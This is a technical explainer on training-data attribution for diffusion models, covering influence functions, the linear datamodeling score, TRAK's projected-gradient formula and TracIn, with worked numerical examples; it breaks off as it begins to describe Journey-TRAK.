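# Gradient-based training-data attribution for diffusion models: how TRAK-style influence estimates work and why they need the model's parameters

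## What it means for a training image to influence a generated one

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a chosen output of the trained model. For an image generator, the output is usually a generated image, and the scores rank the training images by how much each contributed to it. This report covers diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing noise over many steps. Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model, is one example.

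People want influence scores for different reasons. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) discusses artists who seek credit or payment when a model draws on their work. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) mentions copyright lawsuits against image companies and the more everyday need to find and delete the training images behind an unwanted output. These uses all require a definition of "influence" that can in principle be checked, which in turn requires some idea of how training images affect a model.

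### Training and sampling

The network at the centre of a diffusion model takes a noisy image and predicts the noise in it. Most attribution experiments use the version developed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), or a close variant.

Training repeats a short loop. Take a training image $x_0$. Pick a timestep $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, where a high $t$ means a noisier image; Ho and colleagues set $T = 1000$. Draw a noise image $\epsilon$, with every pixel value coming from a standard normal distribution, and mix it with the picture:

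$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule and falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the picture keeps about 28 per cent of its original strength at $t = 500$ and less than 1 per cent at $t = 1000$. The network then receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs a prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, the millions of numbers that training sets. The squared distance between the true noise and the predicted noise is the error, and gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Averaging the error over timesteps and noise draws gives the denoising loss of one image:

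$$\ell(\theta, x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the mean of $\ell(\theta, x_n)$ over all $N$ training images.

Even for one image, the loss is an average over a thousand noise levels and any number of noise draws, so we have to estimate its value and derivative by sampling. The loss also simplifies a bound on the probability that the model assigns to the data. Each timestep has its own weight in that bound, but Ho and colleagues dropped the weights because the generated images looked better without them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training photographs, this improved the FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better). A low denoising loss on an image is therefore only a rough sign that the model is likely to generate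 it.

Sampling runs in the other direction. It begins with pure noise $x_T$ and computes a slightly cleaner image at each step:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the schedule's factor for a single step (multiplying these factors up to step $t$ gives $\bar\alpha_t$), and $\sigma_t z$ is a small amount of fresh noise, which the last step omits. The sampler subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, rescales, and repeats until it reaches $x_0$. This loop uses no training images, so the training set can affect the picture only through $\theta$. This is the basic reason gradient-based attribution operates on the weights.

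Large text-to-image models add a compression stage. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach, called latent diffusion. An encoder turns each image into a smaller array, the latent. The model trains and samples on latents, and a decoder converts the finished latent back into pixels. The denoising loss has the same form, but the encoded image replaces $x_0$. The text prompt enters through extra layers in the network, so the predicted noise depends on both the caption and the noisy latent.

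Many users adapt an existing model instead of training one from the start. They often use LoRA, a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed for language models. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a rank-4 correction to it has only 8,000 to train. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion this way on paintings, using rank 128 and 25.5 million trainable parameters. Attribution in that set-up covers only the paintings. It leaves out the far larger collection of images used to train the frozen weights, however much they contributed to the generated picture.

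### The counterfactual question

The standard definition of influence compares two models. One trained on everything; the other trained on everything except the image under study. To compare them one needs an output function, a single number $m(\theta, \hat{x})$ that depends on the weights and on the generated image $\hat{x}$, which plays the role of the query. The leave-one-out effect of training image $x_j$ is the difference

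$$\Delta_j = m(\theta_{-j}, \hat{x}) - m(\theta, \hat{x}),$$

where $\theta_{-j}$ are the weights that training would have produced without $x_j$. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) gives the definition in this form for diffusion models. A common choice for $m$ is the denoising loss on the generated picture. A positive $\Delta_j$ then means that the model without $x_j$ is worse at denoising that picture, so $x_j$ had helped. A negative value is possible too, and means that $x_j$ got in the way.

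*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) states the same idea in terms of sets. If the influential images are removed from the training data, the model should lose its ability to generate the output. Measuring the influence of a set can give a different result from measuring each image separately. If a training set holds two copies of one painting, for example, removing either copy may change almost nothing because the other remains, while removing both may change a great deal. *GUDA* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring whole groups, such as an artistic style. It also cautions that "counterfactual" in this literature refers to a comparison between models trained with and without some data, not to a stronger claim about what caused one particular picture.

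A training image's influence on a generated one depends on how it affected training, and so on all the other training images as well, whereas resemblance depends only on the two images being compared. A training image may look very much like the output and still be redundant, because the network learned the same thing from a hundred others. Searching for the training images that most resemble the output therefore doesn't measure influence, although it takes much less computation and the results often look convincing.

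*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) reports stronger evidence against the look-alike theory. In a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made the model less confident that a given test image was a 7, even though counting overlapping pixels would have classed those images as helpful.

For diffusion models, the evidence linking resemblance to influence is more mixed. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) reports an experiment with 23 ensembles of diffusion models and 1,000 generated samples from each. When the training sets were small, the training data singled out by a counterfactual test looked like the samples, but the resemblance weakened as the training sets grew. Mlodozeniec and colleagues judged the highest-scoring images in their experiments to be perceptually very relevant. Resemblance is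 therefore some evidence of influence, and the score at the end of this section makes it possible to measure how much.

The obvious way to compute $\Delta_j$ is to delete $x_j$, retrain the model and compare the results. One such run is feasible for a small model, but attribution needs a score for every training image, and so $N$ further training runs. Zheng and colleagues ruled this out as intractable in their experiments, where some of the training sets had only 5,000 images. Retraining is even less feasible for large models. Rombach and colleagues reported in 2021 that training the strongest diffusion models of the day took 150 to 1,000 days of computation on a V100, a data-centre graphics card. At the lower figure, leaving out each of 50,000 images in turn would take 7.5 million card-days, or about 20,000 years on a single card. Hardware has improved since then, but not nearly enough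 to make the method practical, and training sets for text-to-image models run to hundreds of millions of images.

Randomness in training also makes influence harder to measure. Two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models if the initial weights or the order of the images differ. Removing one image in 50,000 may well have a smaller effect than changing the random seed, so an experimenter would have to repeat each run several times and average the results.

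Retraining is still used to test influence scores produced by methods that need less computation. The experimenter removes the top-ranked images for a generated picture, retrains the model once, and generates again from the same starting noise. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) uses this design. It relies on the fact that two diffusion models trained separately on the same dataset turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, so a large change after the removal is evidence that the missing images influenced the picture. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) calls this kind of test the only reliable one. To reduce the number of retraining runs, it removes the top 2 per cent of images for each of 20 generated pictures in a single run, up to 40 per cent of the data in all,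 and repeats the procedure six times with different seeds.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning. The method considers gradually reducing an image's weight in the training loss, because calculus cannot directly handle removing the image all at once. The two-step derivation below follows Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

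**How the weights move.** Let $\theta^\star$ be the weights that minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}$. Now subtract a small multiple $w$ of the loss on image $x_j$, and let $\theta(w)$ be the new minimiser:

$$\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) - w\,\ell(\theta, x_j)$$

At $w = 0$ nothing has changed. At $w = 1/N$ the term for $x_j$ has vanished from the average, and $\theta(w)$ is exactly the leave-one-out model. At a minimum the gradient, the vector of derivatives with respect to all the weights, is zero. So for every $w$

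$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta(w)) - w\,\nabla\ell(\theta(w), x_j) = 0.$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $w$ and set $w = 0$. The result is $H\,\theta'(0) - \nabla\ell(\theta^\star, x_j) = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\theta^\star$. Solving for $\theta'(0)$ gives the speed at which the best weights move as the image starts to lose its say:

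$$\theta'(0) = H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^\star, x_j)$$

Extending this straight line to $w = 1/N$ estimates the total change in the parameters as $\theta_{-j} - \theta^\star \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta^\star, x_j)$.

The estimate's accuracy is easy to check for a toy model with a single parameter $\theta$ and loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x_n)^2$ on each data point, because training just finds the mean. With the data 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the last point is $3 - 6 = -3$. The formula predicts that dropping the 6 will change $\theta$ by $\frac{1}{4}\times(-3) = -0.75$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual change is $-1$. The estimate has the right direction but is a quarter too small, because the linear approximation ignores that removing a point also removes its contribution to the curvature of the loss. With 1,000 data points,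 the estimate would be too small by one part in a thousand.

**How the output moves with the weights.** For a small change in the weights, the output function changes by its own gradient times that change. Combining this with the first step gives the influence function:

$$m(\theta_{-j}, \hat{x}) - m(\theta^\star, \hat{x}) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\;\nabla m(\theta^\star, \hat{x})^\top\; H^{-1}\;\nabla\ell(\theta^\star, x_j)$$

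The rightmost factor, $\nabla\ell(\theta^\star, x_j)$, is the per-example gradient of the training image. During training, this image pulled the weights in the direction that lowers its own loss. The gradient gives the direction and strength of that pull, which disappears when the image is removed. An image that the model already handles perfectly exerts almost no pull. For this reason, training points with a high loss had more influence in the classifiers that Koh and Liang analysed, and outliers could dominate the weights.

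The middle factor, $H^{-1}$, represents what Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training points. In directions where the training loss curves steeply, a small change in the weights would worsen the predictions on many other images, so removing $x_j$ barely moves the weights. A gradient of the same size moves them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

The gradient on the left, $\nabla m(\theta^\star, \hat{x})$, is the sensitivity of the output to each weight. A training image may have changed some weights a lot and still have no influence on the generated image if that image does not depend on those weights.

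Koh and Liang checked that the factors are needed by removing them one at a time when computing influence for their classifier of 1s and 7s. Without the term for the training loss, many points with almost no influence received high scores. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so the overlap between two images can't be negative either. The full formula identified the 7s that were harmful.

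Some papers write the formula with the opposite sign, since Koh and Liang increase the weight of an example while Mlodozeniec and colleagues decrease it. Others drop the factor $1/N$. Changing the sign reverses the order of the ranking, but dropping the factor has no effect on it.

All three factors are derivatives with respect to the weights at $\theta^\star$, so evaluating the formula as it stands requires the weights. Even with them, the calculation takes a lot of computation and memory. The CIFAR-10 model of Zheng and colleagues, which is small by current standards, has 35.7 million parameters. Each gradient has as many entries, and the Hessian has about 1.3 quadrillion, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. One way to reduce the computation is TRAK, a 2023 method that shortens the gradients before comparing them.

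The derivation also assumed that training reaches an exact minimum and that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). When both assumptions hold, the estimates are very accurate. For a digit classifier with such a loss, Koh and Liang took the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence on one test image, retrained without each in turn, and found that the predicted and actual changes matched closely. A diffusion model satisfies neither assumption, so its influence scores have to be tested separately.

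### The linear datamodeling score

Comparing each score with a true leave-one-out effect would require all the retraining that the influence function was meant to avoid. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test that needs far fewer models, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The test is to remove many training images at random, retrain, and check whether the attribution scores predict the effect.

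The procedure starts from $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training set, commonly half its size. The experimenter trains a new model on each subset and records its output $m(\theta_{S_i}, \hat{x})$ for the query image. The attribution method supplies a prediction for each subset, namely the sum of the scores $\tau_j$ of the images in it:

$$g(S_i) = \sum_{j \in S_i} \tau_j$$

A score here has to describe the effect of including an image, so scores for removal change sign first. The scores are then added up, which follows from influence functions because their straight-line approximation treats the effect of a group as the sum of the individual effects. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the $M$ outputs and the $M$ predictions. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and $-1$ if one is the reverse of the other. A method's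 overall score is its average LDS over many query images.

For example, suppose four training images, A to D, have scores of 6, 3, 1 and 0, and there are four subsets of two images each.

| Images kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C | 7 | 2 | 0.55 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C | 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |
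| C, D | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0 |

The scores put the subsets in the right order except for one swap of neighbours in the middle. When there are no ties, Spearman's formula needs only the differences $d_i$ between the two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

The LDS depends only on order, so it would still be 0.8 if all the retrained outputs were ten times larger. A good score therefore does not show that a method estimates the size of an effect correctly.

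In a real benchmark, $M$ is larger and a single swap hardly affects the LDS. Park and colleagues estimated the LDS with 100 to 500 models. Zheng and colleagues trained 192 models, three with different seeds on each of 64 half-size subsets, and averaged the three outputs for each subset to reduce the effect of chance. That is a lot of training for a small benchmark, but the same models can be reused for every query image and attribution method.

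Papers usually print the LDS as a percentage, so the 0.8 above would appear as 80. Published figures for diffusion models are much lower. For images generated by a model trained on 5,000 small photographs of cars and horses, Zheng and colleagues measured 15.87 for TRAK and 25.67 for D-TRAK, their variant of it, with gradients at 100 timesteps. Ranking the training images by their similarity to the generated image scored 5.44 with raw pixels and 4.01 with CLIP, a network that places images with related content close together. On this test, resemblance to a generated image is a very poor guide to influence on it, and even D-TRAK predicts the order of the retrained models only loosely.

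## How TRAK turns gradients into influence scores

TRAK was first developed for classifiers, networks that choose one label from a fixed list, and its formula is easiest to follow in that setting. TRAK stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel". The kernel is a table of inner products between the gradients of different examples, and "after" means that the gradients are taken at the end of training. Random projection shortens these gradients.

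Influence functions are hard to apply to a large network because the Hessian is too big to invert and the loss isn't convex. Park and colleagues avoided both problems by replacing the network with a simpler model, a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's own gradients. TRAK estimates leave-one-out effects in this model with an accurate, long-established approximation, then averages the results over several trained networks and shrinks the small scores to zero.

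### Replacing the network with a linear model

The calculation starts from an output function $f(z;\theta)$, where $z$ is an example, meaning an image together with its label. For classifiers, Park and colleagues chose

$$f(z;\theta) = \log\frac{p(z;\theta)}{1-p(z;\theta)},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The value is 0 when $p$ is 0.5, about 2.2 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99.

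The first step is to linearise this function at the final weights $\theta^\star$:

$$\hat f(z;\theta) = f(z;\theta^\star) + \nabla f(z;\theta^\star)^\top(\theta - \theta^\star)$$

For each example, the gradient on the right is a fixed list of numbers, one per weight. So $\hat f$ is an ordinary linear model in $\theta$, and the gradient entries are its input features, like age and income in a textbook regression.

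The choice of $f$ makes this a logistic regression in particular. Logistic regression computes a linear score $s$, converts it into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for the right answer, and picks weights that minimise $\log(1+e^{-s})$ summed over the training examples. Putting $f$ in place of $s$ gives

$$\log\left(1+e^{-f}\right) = \log\left(1+\frac{1-p}{p}\right) = -\log p,$$

which is the usual training loss of a classifier. The identity holds for a thousand labels as well as for two, because $f$ compares the correct label with all the others taken together. A linear approximation to $p$ itself would soon fail, since a straight line eventually goes above 1 and a probability can't.

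Linearisation is reasonable only near $\theta^\star$. Deleting one image probably moves the weights very little if everything else about training stays the same. But a second run with a different random seed can reach quite different weights, and the linear model around $\theta^\star$ contains no information about that second network. TRAK addresses this problem with the averaging step described below.

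### Shortening the gradients

The linear model still has as many inputs as the network has weights. For the CIFAR-10 diffusion model in the previous section, which has 35.7 million parameters, one gradient takes up about 143 megabytes at four bytes per number, and the gradients of 50,000 training images take up about 7 terabytes. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which here is about $4.5\times10^{22}$. They avoided this by iteratively approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and one gradient, without forming the Hessian itself.

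TRAK makes the vectors shorter instead. The second step multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ with one row per weight and only $k$ columns:

$$\phi(z) = P^\top \nabla f(z;\theta^\star)$$

Each of the $k$ entries of $\phi(z)$ is a random weighted sum of all the entries of the gradient. These sums roughly preserve the inner products between gradients. Suppose the entries of one column $u$ of $P$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then for any two gradients $g$ and $g'$, the expected value of $(u^\top g)(u^\top g')$ is $g^\top g'$. A single column gives a very noisy estimate, but averaging over $k$ columns makes the typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. For two perpendicular gradients of length 1, that error is about 0.022 with 2,048 columns and 0.007 with 20,480.

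TRAK's *API reference* lists the lower figure as the default. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses the higher one for CIFAR-10 classifiers and 4,096 for a language task. With 20,480 columns, the 7 terabytes shrink to about 4 gigabytes, and the matrix to invert has 20,480 rows instead of 35.7 million. Inverting it takes on the order of 9 trillion operations, which a modern graphics card can do in a few seconds. $P$ would be enormous, but a program doesn't have to store it because it can regenerate the entries from a random seed as needed.

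Projection also makes the inverse possible. With more weights than training examples, the matrix of summed gradient products has no inverse, because 50,000 gradients can't span 35.7 million directions. After projection, the matrix usually has an inverse if $k$ is smaller than the number of examples, which is also a reason not to make $k$ too large. In Park and colleagues' tests, accuracy first rose with $k$ and then fell, and the best $k$ was higher when they averaged over more models.

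The usual justification for random projection is that it approximately preserves the distances within a fixed set of points, a result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that this isn't enough to justify projection in TRAK, because TRAK inverts a matrix built from the projected vectors. Inversion divides by the variation in each direction, so a small error in a direction where the gradients hardly vary can cause a large error in the score.

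### The leave-one-out formula

The third step estimates how the logistic regression would change without training example $i$. TRAK starts from the weights that minimise the loss on all $n$ training examples, removes example $i$ from the loss, and takes one step of Newton's method, which fits a quadratic to the loss at the current weights and moves to the quadratic's minimum.

Write $\phi_i$ for the projected gradient of training example $i$, and $\Phi$ for the matrix with $n$ rows and $k$ columns that has these vectors as its rows. At the starting point the slopes of all the individual losses cancel out. Deleting example $i$ leaves a slope of $(1-p_i)\,\phi_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. The curvature of the full loss is $\Phi^\top R\,\Phi$, where $R$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$, and deleting the example removes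 its share of that too. Working out the jump gives the change in the output for a query $z$:

$$f(z;\theta^\star) - f(z;\theta_{-i}) \;\approx\; \frac{\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i}{1-p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i}\,(1-p_i)$$

A positive value means that the model is more confident in the query's correct label with example $i$ than without it.

In the previous section's toy example, the influence function gave a change of 0.75 instead of 1. The denominator, which is 1 minus the data point's leverage, corrects this error. The leverage in that example is $\frac14$, so the corrected change is $0.75/(1-\frac14) = 1$.

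TRAK nevertheless drops the denominator and replaces $R$ with the identity matrix, which gives every training example's contribution to the curvature the same weight. Park and colleagues found that neither simplification affected accuracy much. The result for the denominator isn't obvious, because leverages average $k/n$, which is about 0.41 with 20,480 dimensions and 50,000 images, large enough to matter. If most images have similar leverage, though, dropping the denominator mainly rescales the scores, and rescaling doesn't change the LDS.

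What remains is the single-model formula, which gives the scores for all $n$ training examples at once:

$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^\top\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\,\Phi^\top Q$$

The row vector $\phi(z)^\top$ is the query's projected gradient, with $k$ entries. The $k$ by $k$ matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is the sum of the outer products of each training example's feature vector with itself. It replaces the Hessian and is related to a compressed form of the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common approximation to the Hessian. The columns of $\Phi^\top$ are the projected gradients of the training examples. $Q$ is an $n$ by $n$ diagonal matrix whose $i$th diagonal entry is $1-p_i$.

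By the chain rule, the gradient of the training loss on an example is the gradient of $f$ times the derivative of the loss with respect to $f$. The entries of $Q$ are the sizes of these derivatives, which for a classifier are $1-p_i$. An example that the model classifies correctly with 99 per cent confidence gets a factor of 0.01, while a misclassified example can get a factor close to 1. The formula therefore has the same three parts as the influence function: the sensitivity of the output, the resistance of the other training data, and the pull of the training example. If the output function is the training loss itself, as it often is for diffusion models, the derivative is 1 for every example and $Q$ is the identity matrix.

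The program computes $\Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ once and stores it. Each new query then requires one gradient, one projection and about a billion multiplications for a training set of 50,000 examples.

### A small example

Suppose that there are three training images with two features each, $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0,1)$ and $C=(1,1)$, and that the query has the features $(1,0)$. Let $Q$ be the identity. Then

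$$\Phi^\top\Phi = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the query by the inverse gives $(\frac23, -\frac13)$, and each training image's score is the dot product of its features with that vector. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with a second copy of $A$ in the training set.

| Training image | Features | Plain dot product | TRAK score | TRAK score with two copies of A |
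|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2/3 | 2/5 for each copy |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | −1/3 | −1/5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

By plain dot products, $A$ and $C$ are equally influential and $B$ is irrelevant. To see why the inverse matrix changes this, think of a linear model with two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which fits one target number for each image by least squares. It needs $\theta_1$ to be close to $A$'s target, $\theta_2$ to be close to $B$'s, and the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$ to be close to $C$'s. The output for the query is just $\theta_1$, and solving the regression gives

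$$\theta_1 = \tfrac23\,(\text{target of }A) - \tfrac13\,(\text{target of }B) + \tfrac13\,(\text{target of }C).$$

These coefficients are the TRAK scores. Raising $C$'s target increases the sum of the two weights, but $\theta_1$ gets only part of the increase, so $C$ has a lower score than $A$. Raising $B$'s target increases $\theta_2$, and $\theta_1$ falls because the sum must stay near $C$'s target. $B$ therefore affects the output through $C$, even though it has nothing in common with the query.

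Adding a second copy of $A$ doesn't change the dot products, but it lowers each copy's score from 2/3 to 2/5 because the two copies' effects overlap. Together they score 4/5, more than the single image did. The inverse matrix is the only part of the formula that accounts for the rest of the training set. Without it, the score would depend only on the two images being compared.

Using the model's actual probabilities in $Q$ can change the ranking again. If the model gives $A$, $B$ and $C$ probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99, the original scores become about 0.067, −0.167 and 0.003, so $B$ now has the largest effect.

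Later users of the formula often add a ridge term, a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, to $\Phi^\top\Phi$ before inverting it. This keeps the inverse from becoming very large in directions where the gradients barely vary. It also brings the scores closer to plain dot products. In the example, $\lambda = 1$ gives scores of 3/8, −1/8 and 2/8, and with $\lambda = 50$ the scores of $A$ and $C$ differ by only 2 per cent. The TRAK software sets $\lambda$ to 0 by default, and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) tries five values from 0.005 to 50. Choosing $\lambda$ is awkward because measuring the LDS of each candidate requires a set of retrained models.

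### Averaging over models and removing small scores

A score from one network reflects randomness in its training run as well as the random numbers in $P$. The fourth step therefore trains $M$ networks and averages their scores. It averages scores rather than gradients because every network's scores refer to the same training images, while the weights of separately trained networks don't correspond to each other.

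TRAK averages the part with the inverse matrix and the part with the probabilities separately, and only then multiplies them. Let $a_m(z)$ be the product that comes before $Q$ in the single-model formula, computed with the $m$th network, and let $Q_m$ be that network's $Q$. The averaged score is then

$$\tau(z) = \frac{a_1(z)+\dots+a_M(z)}{M}\cdot\frac{Q_1+\dots+Q_M}{M}.$$

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (November 2026) still uses this method, with up to 20 networks per score on CIFAR-10.

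Each of the $M$ networks trains on its own random subset of the data, commonly half. Training them all on the full set with different seeds would also average out the randomness of training, but a run on half the data takes about half as long. More importantly, networks trained on the full set show an image's effect only when all the other images are present, and that effect can be close to zero if the image has a near-duplicate. With random halves, about half of the networks trained on one of the duplicates are not trained on the other, so the average includes cases where the image matters. This average is also closer to what the LDS measures.

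The last step, soft-thresholding, sets every score between $-c$ and $c$ to zero, where $c$ is a chosen cut-off, and moves all the others towards zero by $c$. With a cut-off of 0.4, the scores 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3 from the example become 0.27, 0 and 0. This step is based on the assumption that only a few training images matter for any one query. If so, most of the 50,000 scores are noise, and without thresholding that noise would build up when thousands of scores are added to predict the effect of a subset.

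Linearisation, projection and the simplified Newton step are all approximations. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that together they can change the exact ranking of training examples, but TRAK still separates highly influential examples from weakly influential ones.

### The original tests

In 2023, Park and colleagues tested TRAK on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and on a language model for QNLI, a benchmark in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. To measure the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of each training set and trained up to five models on each half.

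The main method to compare TRAK against was one that uses no gradients. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated training as a black box and learned to predict its results. They trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers on random halves of the data. For each test image, they recorded each classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. They then fitted a linear regression, the datamodel, to predict this difference from 50,000 zeros and ones that show which training images were present. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets many of them to zero, on the same assumption as TRAK's thresholding. Each remaining coefficient is the influence of one training image.

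On new random subsets, the predicted outputs had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual ones. Ilyas and colleagues also used the coefficients to choose which training images to delete. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, they could make the classifier mislabel the image by removing fewer than 200 training images chosen for it, 0.4 per cent of the set. The training images with the largest positive coefficients tended to resemble the test image and share its class, so resemblance and influence overlapped for these classifiers.

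Datamodels are hard for other methods to match on the LDS, because their regression fits the quantity that the LDS tests. They also take a lot of computation. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers, and at 17 seconds each on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, that comes to 59 days on one card. For a diffusion model that needs a day per run, the same number of runs would take about 820 years.

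TRAK reached accuracy comparable to that of datamodels with, on average, over 100 times less computation, because it has access to the weights. Fitting a datamodel uses only one number per query from each trained network, the output, and the regression has to estimate 50,000 coefficients from these outputs. With gradients, TRAK can get thousands of numbers for every training image from the same network, since they measure how each image affects the weights and how the weights affect the output.

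TRAK is no longer the most accurate method of its kind. *Daunce* (2025), which bases its scores on estimates of the model's uncertainty, reports consistently higher LDS than TRAK for a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Newer papers still use TRAK as a baseline.

### TracIn, which leaves out the inverse matrix

An older and simpler method shows what the inverse matrix contributes. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which estimates influence from the steps of the actual training run rather than from a hypothetical second run. When gradient descent processes training example $z_i$ with step size $\eta$, it moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell(\theta,z_i)$. To a first approximation, the loss on a query $z$ then falls by $\eta$ times the dot product of the loss gradients for $z_i$ and $z$. Adding this up over every step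 that used $z_i$ gives its total contribution. On a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in loss per step was 0.978.

Nobody stores the weights after every step, so the practical version uses a few checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i,z) = \sum_{c}\eta_c\,\nabla\ell(\theta_c,z_i)^\top\nabla\ell(\theta_c,z)$$

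The sum runs over the checkpoints $c$, and $\eta_c$ is the step size at each. TracIn can shorten the gradients by random projection too, but it needs no matrix inversion and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only a few checkpoints may reduce accuracy. Garima and colleagues found that a checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the step-by-step scores better than the last one, because the gradients become very small once the loss levels off.

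TracIn divides the fall in the loss during training among the examples that produced it, rather than measuring a leave-one-out effect. If the training set contains two copies of a painting, each receives full credit for the training steps that used it. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage over influence functions, which can give both copies a score near zero. It is an advantage for dividing payments among artists, but a drawback for predicting what happens after a deletion.

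The main test of TracIn measures how well it finds outliers, which is a different task from predicting the results of retraining. In the test, 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images had wrong labels, and each method ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. TracIn put more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions put less than half of them there. Both methods used only the last layer of the network because the full Hessian required too much computation.

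The inverse matrix makes a large difference on that second task. When Park and colleagues removed it from TRAK, leaving essentially a dot product of gradients, the correlation with retrained models' outputs fell from 0.499 to 0.056. But the matrix alone doesn't guarantee good scores. *ExPLAIND* (2025) computed TRAK from a single CIFAR classifier, without the averaging step, and measured an LDS of 0.05, the same as for TracIn. The two experiments used different models and settings, so they don't show exactly how much of TRAK's accuracy comes from averaging. Scores from a single model aren't always this poor. Zheng and colleagues computed TRAK from one diffusion model and measured an LDS about three times as high.

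## Choosing what to attribute: a denoising step, a region or a concept

TRAK traces a single number back to the training examples, and for a classifier the obvious choice is the probability of the correct label. A diffusion model produces an image instead, and the sampler runs the network up to a thousand times to make it. Even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and treating each one as a separate output would require 3,072 gradients for every training image. The user therefore has to choose an output function that reduces the pixel values and sampling steps to one number, and different choices identify different training images as influential.

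### A single denoising step

In *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues adapted TRAK to diffusion models by attributing one denoising step at a time. Later papers call the method Journey-TRAK.

A partly denoised image $x_t$ doesn't determine the final picture, because the sampler adds fresh noise at almost every remaining step. Restarting from the same $x_t$ many times gives different pictures, which are samples from the distribution $p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x_t)$. At $t = T$ this distribution contains everything the model can generate. It narrows as $t$ falls, and at $t = 0$ only one picture is left.

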